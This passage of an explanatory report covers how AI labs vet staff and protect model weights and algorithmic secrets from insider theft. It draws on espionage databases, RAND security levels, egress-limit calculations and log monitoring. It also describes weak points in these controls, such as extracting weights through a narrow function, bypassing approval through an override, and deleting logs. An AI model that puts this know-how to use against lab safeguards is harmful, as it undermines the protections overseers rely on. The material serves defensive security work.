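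American records give more detail, though they cover only espionage and closely related crimes. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon institute, keeps a database of American spies. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) analysed 150 of them in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* and concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy. A quarter of the 150 had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to attempt espionage.

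In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), the database had grown to 209 people. Adding up the clearance levels shows that 138 of them, about two-thirds, held a security clearance when they began spying, so they had already passed the government's checks. Another 62 did not hold one, and the status of nine is unknown. The share with a clearance was lower, at 55%, among the 67 who began after 1989, partly because prosecutors had started to treat more kinds of offence as espionage. About half of that group were 40 or older when they started, long after most people's first background check.

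Many of the 138 probably had nothing to hide when they applied, and a clearance is what gives most spies something to sell, so the figure is not a count of vetting failures. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many people held clearances and never spied, and how many would-be spies the checks turned away. The database includes only Americans whose cases appear in open sources, so it leaves out spies who have not been caught and those whose cases remain secret.

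Of the 62 people without clearances, 21 worked with an accomplice who had one, and another ten relied on their memory of secrets from earlier work. Robert Hoffman, a retired navy technician, wrote out what he remembered about tracking submarines and left it in a hollow tree for FBI agents he believed were Russians. An AI lab faces the same risk from former researchers who remember a training method, and it can no longer vet them.

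### What vetting can stop

An identity check avoids much of the base-rate problem because a false alarm is easy to resolve. If a document looks wrong, the applicant can produce another or come to the office, which provides the accurate second test that the polygraph lacks. The check can also matter a good deal. Of 11 recent American spies whom The Washington Times (2008) described, nine had clearances, and three of those nine had concealed parts of their past, invented identities or used false documents when they applied. Eleven people are too few to establish a trend, but someone could in principle have checked these three applicants' lies about their past.

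Vetting can miss impostors. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer who used a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. The company noticed when his work laptop began loading malicious software. A lab that hires remotely therefore needs to confirm that the person it interviews is the person whose record it checks, which a longer search of the record will not do.

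Planted applicants who use their own names are harder to spot. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers and told him to look for a Washington job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department, obtained a Top Secret clearance and, with his wife, spied for Cuba for 30 years. Herbig also lists Glenn Shriver, whom Chinese intelligence officers paid while he applied to the CIA. Shriver never got the job and went to prison for four years. Both men sought access for a foreign government, and their prospective employers would have lost very little by rejecting them.

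Vetting can also deter people. NPSA lists deterrence among the purposes of pre-employment screening, alongside detecting people with harmful intentions and denying them jobs. Based on field reports and indirect evidence, the National Research Council thought polygraphs were likely to have some value for deterring spies and drawing out admissions, but it pointed out that this value comes from what people believe about the test and not from its accuracy. A spy who has read the research therefore has less reason to fear the test, and employers who trust it too much may relax other precautions because everyone has passed. Nobody can count the spies who decided not to apply, and some honest people presumably stay away for the same reasons.

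Checks during employment are meant to catch people who become disloyal after they are hired. Harold James Nicholson, a career CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, which he blamed on a costly divorce. In October 1995 he failed a routine polygraph. That led investigators to examine his travel and finances and put him under surveillance, and they arrested him in November 1996. The National Research Council recommended that agencies, if they use polygraphs at all, treat a failed one this way, as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for punishment. But Nicholson had been selling secrets for 16 months when he failed the polygraph, and Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six people who were already spying when the government screened them and still kept their clearances.

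Repeated checks are also limited by how rare spies are. Four-fifths of the 150 spies in the 2002 study showed at least one condition or behaviour that the government's guidelines treat as a security concern, but so do a great many loyal people. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that these signs cannot predict espionage by themselves. Neither can personal crises, and a lab that investigated every engineer who got divorced would investigate many loyal people.

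Much of the useful information has to come from staff, who may not give it. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii who had to declare his foreign contacts, altered his Chinese girlfriend's name on the form so that she appeared to be a man. Colleagues have turned in some spies, but their reluctance to report has protected others. For MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent employees increasingly blatant messages copied from real approaches by foreign recruiters, and no more than 39% reported them.

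Even so, both PERSEREC studies and Whitty's court cases support spending more on the years after hiring. Herbig and Wiskoff recommend this, and Whitty and colleagues see a case for continuous evaluation because the thieves they studied took many different routes to theft. These routes often included things an employer could learn about, such as an approach from a rival company, overseas travel or a presentation to an outside audience. An employer could also have learned about Linwei Ding's undisclosed company in China. None of these things proves wrongdoing, and most overseas trips are holidays. But if the person has also copied a large number of files that their work does not explain, an investigator has reason to ask questions.

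### What AI labs say they do

AI labs now claim to use both kinds of vetting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. Anthropic told the newspaper it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has also recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security.

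Anthropic made the most specific disclosure in the document it filed with the US securities regulator before its shares began trading in November 2026. It told investors that it had been, and expected to remain, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups might put pressure on employees after they join. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Most of those dangers are only possibilities, but Anthropic said that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there.

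The two warnings need different remedies. Identity checks before hiring can catch an impostor, while pressure on existing staff requires later checks and someone a frightened employee can tell. The filing does not show how many impostors applied or whether any were hired, and a promise of strict vetting does not show how often the vetting is wrong. The labs do not appear to rely on vetting alone. OpenAI has put turnstiles and separate access rules around parts of its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter.

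### Screening by nationality

A lab that worries about foreign governments may be tempted to screen out people from particular countries, and the security argument for this has some merit. A government can appeal to an expatriate's patriotism, offer a career at home or threaten relatives who still live there. It has fewer ways to influence someone with no connection to the country. Joel Brenner, then a senior US counterintelligence official, called dual loyalty a problem on a scale unknown "since the Revolution", according to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*.

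PERSEREC's figures partly support this. Naturalised citizens made up 17% of the 150 spies in the 2002 study and 3.8% of the American population. Foreign intelligence services had recruited 46% of the naturalised spies but only 17% of those born in the United States, who more often volunteered. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 23 were naturalised. Divided loyalties were a motive for 17 of those 23, compared with 13 of the 44 who were American by birth.

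The comparison with the whole population is rough. Most Americans have no access to secrets, so a fair comparison would use people with similar access. Agencies may also have hired immigrants for jobs that deal with their countries of origin, and investigators may watch some communities more closely and so catch more spies there. Because the database contains only American citizens, it provides no direct evidence about the foreign nationals who work at AI labs on visas.

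Even if the figures are right, a rule against naturalised citizens would exclude 380 people in the National Research Council's example of 10,000 employees and 10 spies. On average, fewer than two of those excluded would be spies, a PPV of about 0.45%, and more than eight spies would remain on the staff. The more sensitive polygraph would have a similar PPV but miss far fewer spies. The rule also would not have excluded Kendall Myers, who spied for Cuba, because he was born in the United States.

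The rule would also do much more harm at an AI lab, because immigrants make up far more than 3.8% of the people who can do the work. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. A lab that turned them away would give its rivals, some of them Chinese, the knowledge it wanted to protect. People who stay may also come under suspicion in other checks. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the same bodily responses on a polygraph as liars.

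American employers may not discriminate by national origin, and most may not prefer citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. But export controls can require them to consider nationality, because sharing certain technology with a foreign national can count as exporting it. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor in Tennessee, went to prison for four years after he put graduate students from China and Iran on a drone project for the US Air Force and sent research to contacts in China. A lab may therefore have to ask about citizenship before it assigns someone to controlled work, which is a much narrower question than whether to hire them.

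Asking everyone about specific foreign ties is fairer than using a passport as a substitute for them, and it covers more people. Of the 44 American-born spies in the latest PERSEREC group, 19 had business or professional connections abroad. In the 2002 study, foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies who had foreign attachments and 6% of those who had none. That comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it only describes how people who became spies got started. Nobody has published an estimate of how many lab employees with a brother in Shanghai or a business partner in Riyadh will ever steal anything.

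## How can a lab make weights and secrets harder to take?

Even if a lab cannot tell which employees will steal, it can limit how many have the opportunity and make a stolen copy less useful to them. In situational prevention, these measures are called increasing the effort and reducing the rewards.

Much of the public advice on making model weights harder to steal draws on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for the report, which grades a lab's security from level 1 to level 5. Level 3 is the first that is meant to withstand insiders, and most of the measures below start at that level.

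### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another place to steal them from. At RAND's level 2, researchers may copy the weights to another server for an experiment if the copy meets the security rules. At level 3, the weights sit in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot simply make another copy. Criminologists call this removing targets, and shops do it when they keep little cash in the till. Limiting copies does not stop an insider who works on the machines that hold the remaining ones.

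The lab can also use access control to cut the number of people who can reach those copies. Under RAND's level 3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them.

Suppose that one employee in a thousand would steal the weights if given access, the same rate as in the polygraph example. The chance that at least one person with access is a thief is 86% if 2,000 people have access and 2% if 20 do. The 2% figure is probably too low for a real lab, because a foreign intelligence service that knows who the 20 are will concentrate on them. Reducing access also hasn't helped if one of those 20 is a thief.

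Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests that the number matters less if the people with access cannot easily copy what they are working on.

### Using the weights without holding them

Most people who work with a model only need to send it text and read the reply, or adjust it and measure the result. They can do this without the weights file, through a narrow interface, which is software that does only those jobs.

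RAND describes how researchers could fine-tune a model, which means training it further, without reading its weights. One channel takes in data and returns the output of the model's last layer. The researcher works out how that output should change and sends the corrections to a second channel, which carries them back through the model.

Making weights and secrets harder to take is target hardening, like fitting a steering lock to a car, and it is easy to get wrong. A seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight by its number can expose all of them, because a program can call it a trillion times. RAND also warns against letting engineers score the model's output with any formula they choose, because they can work out the weights from the scores.

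Some research needs the weights themselves, especially interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Much of the popular interpretability software gives users full access to the weights. RAND suggests doing this work in a room with no outside connections, where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose the same arrangement for outside auditors, so that a lab no longer has to send them a copy of its model like the one that leaked from Mistral's customer. The auditor hands over phone and bags at the door, works freely inside, and takes nothing out. A cheaper version is a laptop with a screen, a keyboard and no usable ports. Its user could still copy down a page of results by hand, though not a trillion weights.

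Permissions also tend to accumulate. An engineer who helps with one project keeps the access after moving to the next, and a few years later can reach far more than the job requires. At RAND's level 3, nobody has persistent access, so a permission lapses unless someone renews it. This deals well with leftover access, but it would have done little about Linwei Ding, who needed his access for his work at Google.

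### A second person's approval

A lab can require a second person's approval, partly because a narrow interface does not stop the engineer who maintains it. Under two-party authorisation, an engineer who wants to copy the weights to a new data centre files a request, and the system makes the copy only after another authorised person approves it. For a full copy, RAND recommends approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. A lab can also divide a decryption key between two people so that neither part works alone.

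Criminologists would call this extending guardianship. It mainly raises the thief's risk, because a colleague looks at the request, but also the effort, because the thief has to recruit or deceive that colleague. If one employee in a thousand would steal, and the system chose the approver at random, both people would be thieves in about one request in a million. A real thief can do much better than chance by asking a friend to approve the request, or by waiting until the approver is busy and clicking through requests without reading them.

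The draft rules for security level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) require two people to approve any operation on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. Thiergart and colleagues think dual authorisation matters particularly because private companies have limited means of vetting people against sophisticated adversaries. They also pass on the US standards institute's advice to consider rotating the approvers, which makes collusion harder.

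The two-person approval rule has to cover the software that enforces it. If one engineer can change the approval system alone, perhaps through an emergency override, that engineer can avoid the second approval. RAND's level 3 therefore requires two people to approve every change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the requirement. Level 4 adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours, between proposing a change and approving it. Without the wait, someone who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

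Two people can still steal together if they agree to. An employee can also steal alone when the theft doesn't require a colleague's approval, for example by remembering the contents of a document they are allowed to read.

### Keeping secrets in compartments

Algorithmic secrets are harder to confine than weights because researchers use them all day. The secrets are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes compartmentation the main defence and defines five levels for secrets that match the five for weights.

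They explain the levels with an invented lab. One team has developed a training recipe that uses much less computing power than competitors need to reach the same ability. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the lab's systems are better protected, but any employee who can log in can still read the recipe. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part Chen needs.

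The later levels add more controls on that summary. At level 3 each compartment has a codeword, its members sign a separate confidentiality agreement, and software records what passes between compartments. At level 4 two people must approve the transfer, and each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who takes over every server in Chen's compartment still cannot read the recipe. At level 5 Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers in a separate facility prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches her on a physical storage device.

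Chen gets an answer at every level. The change at level 2 takes little effort and already keeps the recipe off her laptop, though it depends on a team leader to judge how much to share.

Compartmentation restricts access to possible targets and conceals their existence, since people are less likely to look for something they do not know exists. It limits what a thief in one compartment can collect, but it does not stop a thief on the team that wrote the training recipe, or a research director whose job is to combine the work of several teams.

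Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with access to the whole codebase may undermine compartmentalization by giving users information from compartments they cannot enter. The assistant therefore needs to check the permissions of the person asking as well as its own.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a shared repository, or "monorepo", that staff complained was too open. According to AsiaOne, the repository was so complicated that it may have put off some thieves in the past, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, services for sharing code and messages, but has since restricted access to sensitive work.

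OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, including the weights. Both accounts can be true, but the reply is more reassuring about weights than about algorithmic secrets, because code that the company doesn't class as most sensitive can still reveal a useful method.

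### How long would a theft take?

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the reasoning behind egress limits, which cap outgoing data. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, so the lab can limit theft without knowing who the thief is or how the theft works. The closest technique on the criminologists' list is screening exits, although a cap only measures how much data leaves and does not inspect it.

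The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = (8 × size in bytes) / (speed in bits per second)

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The table adds two limits that RAND gives as examples, and a smaller version of the model that uses 4 bits per parameter.

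| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (1 terabyte) | 4-bit version (500 gigabytes) | One-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 8 seconds |
| 5% of the full weights per year (RAND, level 4) | 20 years | 10 years | 11 minutes |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND, level 3) | 285 years | 143 years | 2.5 hours |

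RAND equates the limit in the last row with about 100 bits per second, but 400 kilobytes per hour is about 100 bytes per second, or nearly 900 bits.

A thief may not need the full weights. RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models perform decently, and that for some designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. For a 1-terabyte model, the thief would then need only 100 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, the lab would have about nine days to notice the theft, rather than the 93 days it would take to copy the full weights.

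A lab also has to cap the total data that all accounts can take out, because individual allowances add up. In another RAND example, each approved researcher has a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, and there are at most 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need almost 42 years to take the 4-bit version, but someone who controlled all 50 would need ten months. At level 4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the total cap, for instance through cables with limited capacity. An administrator can raise a software limit by changing a setting, but would have to replace the cable to raise this one.

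These limits protect algorithmic secrets far less than they protect weights, because weights are so much larger. If the 500 files that prosecutors described in Ding's case averaged one megabyte each, uploading them at 1 megabit per second would have taken just over an hour. Even at 400 kilobytes per hour it would have taken only 52 days, and his uploads went on for almost a year. Some secrets are smaller still, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an insight that someone can share in a 30-minute call. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop an insider from walking out with a storage drive, so the lab has to disable ports and control what people carry through the door.

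RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a system, are extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, or ineffective and very harmful to it. One difficulty is that the limits also apply to replies to customers, which leave through the same connection. If the data allowed out each year equals 5% of a one-terabyte model, the limit is about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 260 English words per second shared among everyone who uses that installation.

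A lab can make room for legitimate traffic in several ways. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* recommends compressing the text, which usually shrinks far more than weights do. It also suggests having the most capable model answer only short questions from a less capable one, which then writes the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the reply leaves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that a message may leave only if it matches an incoming request.

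Rate limits depend on weights being much larger than the output people need from a model. RAND acknowledges that these limits may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

### Making a copy useless elsewhere

Encryption can make a stolen file less useful to the thief. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but the computer must decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator may then be able to read them from its memory.

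Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside protected hardware. In the version RAND describes, the hardware generates a key and never releases it, and the lab encrypts the weights so that only this key can decrypt them. When a request arrives, the hardware checks that the program carries an approved digital signature. It then decrypts the weights internally, runs the model and sends out only the reply. Someone who copies the encrypted file to another machine can't use it, an approach criminologists call "denying benefits."

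The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, but in mid-2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for everyday use. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on protections in the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and the security that chip makers offered did not cover physical attacks, which a data centre employee is well placed to attempt. An attacker might also extract the weights by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone.

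Better hardware would not stop an insider who can get a malicious program approved and signed, because the chip would run it like any other. Encryption also does little to protect algorithmic secrets, because researchers have to read them to use them.

Someone who only wants to use a model does not need to steal it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A company can end that kind of misuse by closing the account.

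### RAND's levels and the work since

Each of RAND's levels includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The lab trusts employees to keep sensitive data on its own systems, and logs access to the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, but the level does not attempt to stop insiders |
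| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Limits on who has access, narrow interfaces, expiring permissions, two approvals, and screening every six months for people with access |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, and guards so that no one or two people can reach the machines unchecked |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and keys that nobody can recover by another route |

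A lab at level 1 or 2 relies largely on loyalty, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a lab at level 2. RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. An employee working for a foreign state may have that state's tools and advice, and a lab would need level 4 or 5 to be reasonably confident of stopping that employee.

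The levels are expert judgements about what should work, and only two of the 32 people interviewed specialized in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND's 2026 levels for secrets draw on a workshop and interviews, so they too rest on opinion. A lab can aim for a different level for each asset, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets. The upper levels for secrets intrude much more on employees' lives, because researchers take what they know home with them, while the weights can stay in a locked building. Level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, and level 5 bans remote work on the secrets and may require people to live on site.

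In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make it an option for AI labs by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's first draft standard, which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Engineers cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, because every program must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times.

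The draft is still a plan, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse it, and their involvement does not commit either company to following it. MATS, a research training programme, reports in a profile of one team member that the group is prototyping mock data centres with AI labs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at the labs falls short of level 5 and, on the present course, probably will not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

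Private companies may be unable to reach level 5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments can provide some of what that level requires, including counterintelligence support against infiltrators. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is enough for the people who would run the enclaves. Even the most elaborate plan for restricting access therefore depends on vetting the few people who still have access.

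### What the labs promise and what others report

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which insiders it promises to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised, rather than only those who were both. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

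The amended standard still covered an ordinary employee who tried to copy the weights on impulse, but not a sophisticated thief acting alone or a clumsy one recruited by a foreign government. RAND's level 3 does not exclude sophisticated insiders.

The exclusion limits what Anthropic promised, but the company's controls may do more. An egress limit, for example, applies to skilled and clumsy thieves alike, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* names Anthropic as a company that uses one, citing the company's own account. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it describes as a voluntary framework. The footnote is therefore evidence of what the company promised in 2025, not of its present security.

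The other labs made broader promises in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels and recommended higher ones for models that could automate AI research. Meta promised to let only a core research team access a high-risk model. xAI claimed its security was strong enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. A promise to meet a security level or stop a type of attacker gives outsiders little information about how many employees can copy the weights today.

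Reporters have described some of the measures labs use, mostly citing unnamed sources. Besides the turnstiles at OpenAI and the closed building at Meta, Constantin mentions "tented spaces" in OpenAI's offices and a rule that even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab. These barriers make it harder to overhear a conversation or plant a recorder, but they don't restrict what an employee inside can copy from a screen. AsiaOne reports, citing one source, that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. That indicates a large effort, but it doesn't show which permissions have changed.

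*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3. If this commentator's estimate is right, the labs can already stop most insiders who lack a state's resources, which is more than Anthropic promised in 2025.

None of these accounts includes an outside test of whether an employee could get the weights out. Ding's conviction confirms a past failure at Google but does not show how well the company's controls work now. RAND's level 3 includes a more useful test. The lab gives a skilled outside team its system design, its code and an employee's credentials, and the team looks for a way to take the weights. A lab could publish whether the team succeeded without revealing how its defences work.

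## How can a lab make theft more likely to be noticed?

A limit that stretches a theft of weights over nine days helps only if someone notices the theft in that time. An employee who expects colleagues to notice may also decide not to try. Criminologists call raising the chance of being noticed "increasing the risks."

### Capture and punishment

In *Deterrence*, a review of research on how the threat of punishment affects crime, Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, for example, the threat of prison rises steeply at 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, but researchers found almost no drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law, however, lowered arrest rates by about 20% among people who faced at least 25 years for their next serious felony, compared with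 similar people who did not. The evidence on police presence is more consistent. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

A thief is punished only if someone catches them, prosecutors bring a case, a court convicts and a judge imposes a sentence. According to Nagin, the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is almost entirely about the first step, getting caught. People can lose their job and their friends' respect after an arrest, whatever the court later decides. The consequence still has to be unpleasant, but it need not be harsh. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay.

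Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters. NSI (2024), an American research company, ranks it second, after likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin finds that few studies have examined speed and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since some people would rather get a punishment over with.

Secret monitoring can catch a thief, but it cannot deter theft because people respond to the risk they perceive. A lab can tell its staff that it reviews large downloads without publishing the size that triggers a review.

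Nagin also thinks that police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops people from trying, and that better investigation afterwards probably adds little deterrence. At a lab, a colleague who sees a request to copy the weights acts as a sentinel, unlike an investigator who reads the logs a month later. However, most of this evidence comes from street crime. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Insider theft is more like fraud than robbery, and offices don't rely on the police as guardians.

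### A thief with a plane ticket

A longer prison sentence would not matter much to someone living in a country that refuses to extradite. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, three times the maximum for the charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room. On 8 October 2026, prosecutors asked a court to seal his case because they thought he might flee if he heard of it. He had a one-way ticket for four days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*.

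An earlier case shows how quickly a suspect can leave the country. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* concerns two Twitter employees accused of passing users' private information to Saudi officials. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him. Prosecutors did not announce charges until 2019.

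A thief who plans to flee to a safe destination is mainly concerned with the chance of capture before departure. Suppose a lab eventually notices 90% of thefts, but only a third of those before the thief has left. Someone who plans to stay in the country faces a 90% risk of discovery, while someone with a safe destination faces a 30% risk of discovery in time. A state that promises a job and a lawyer also makes capture less harmful to the thief. But it cannot promise that the theft will succeed, and it may not want to lose an employee it has spent years placing, so a high chance of early discovery could still lead it to hold back.

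### Logs and alerts

Most monitoring starts with logs, automatic records of who opened, copied or sent what, but an insider with enough access can delete them. In its complaint against the engineer who left for OpenAI, xAI alleged that he had deleted his browser history and system logs to hide what he had copied.

A lab can keep a thief from deleting or altering log entries by sending each one immediately to a separate system that the people being logged cannot administer. It can also include in each entry a short fingerprint computed from the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the match with every later one. This chaining reveals tampering but does not restore deleted entries, so the lab still needs the separate copy.

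A person or a program then has to check the logs. Simple alerts follow fixed rules, such as flagging any file sent to a personal account. Anomaly detection compares each person's activity with their own past behaviour or with their colleagues' activity, and flags large differences.

Theft can be hard to notice because a thief's behaviour can look ordinary. Dawn Cappelli, who studied insider cases at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, told Silicon UK that most people who steal intellectual property are technical staff who take what they work on. They typically do it at work, in normal hours, with access they are entitled to use.

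Thieves are also rare. Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 staff steal something during the year, each in a single week. Software scores every employee's activity once a week, and it flags 80% of the weeks with a theft and 1% of those without one. The year contains 260,000 employee-weeks, so the software produces about 2,600 false alarms and four true ones. At two hours per alarm, checking them all would take about three full-time investigators.

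The software has the same base-rate problem as the polygraph, but it tests each employee 52 times a year. If false alarms were random, about two in five innocent employees would set off at least one each year. In practice, the same people would probably set them off repeatedly, because some jobs involve moving large files or working at night. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the software could wrongly flag an employee only about once in 65,000 innocent weeks.

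### Looking harder at leavers

A lab can cut the false alarms by concentrating on people who are about to leave. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tested this idea on CERT's collection of American court cases in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*. In 48 cases of intellectual property theft, more than half of the insiders took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving.

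They then looked for cases in which they could date both the last known theft and the departure to within a day. Only 26 of the 93 thefts in the database qualified. They fitted a curve to the gaps between the two dates, which gives the share of last thefts that fall within w days of departure:

share = 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^w

The formula gives about 35% for three weeks, 71% for 60 days and 93% for 130 days. Extending the review beyond 130 days adds little. Moore and colleagues' simulations gave almost exactly 70% for 60 days.

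Moore and colleagues overstate this when they write that about 70% of thieves "can be caught" through a two-month review. The figure is the share of last thefts that happened in that window, and a reviewer would still have to recognise them. They left the problem of telling theft from ordinary work for later research, and they knew of no organisation that had tried the method. They also acknowledge that the curve fits the 26 cases poorly.

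The choice of cases also makes the method look more effective. The sample includes only insiders who stole before leaving and whose employers found out afterwards, so it omits thieves who never left and those caught while still employed. It also omits espionage involving government secrets. Because the researchers counted the last theft, someone who copied files for a year and took one more in the final week falls inside the window.

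Even with those weaknesses, the gain could be large. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 staff leave each year, all five thieves are among them, and 70% of the thefts happen in the last nine weeks before they leave. The table shows the same software applied to both groups.

| | Everyone, all year | Leavers, last nine weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-weeks reviewed | 260,000 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 2,600 | 45 |
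| Thefts flagged, on average | 4 | 2.8 |
| False alarms for each theft flagged | 650 | 16 |

Probably not every thief leaves, but many seem to have somewhere else to work. According to a report covered by Infosecurity Magazine, about 65% of insiders who stole intellectual property had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. About 20% had been recruited by an outsider.

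Moore and colleagues propose that the personnel department tell security staff when someone resigns, so that security staff can review the person's past activity and monitor what they do next. Because some people leave the day they resign, the lab has to keep logs for at least as long as the period under review. If something looks odd, security staff ask the owner of the data, who is more likely to know whether the access made sense. The lab can then raise it at the exit interview, while the person may still have the only copy outside the lab.

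Linwei Ding's case shows how such a review can go wrong. According to the original indictment, Google noticed that he had uploaded more files on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Six days after that conversation he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google searched his older activity only after it learned on 29 December that he had presented his own company to investors. It then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

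The alert worked, and the logs already contained evidence of the earlier thefts, but Google accepted a plausible explanation without looking further back. Searching that employee's logs from the previous two years on the day of the alert would have taken little effort compared with searching everyone's.

### Colleagues, traps and sweeps

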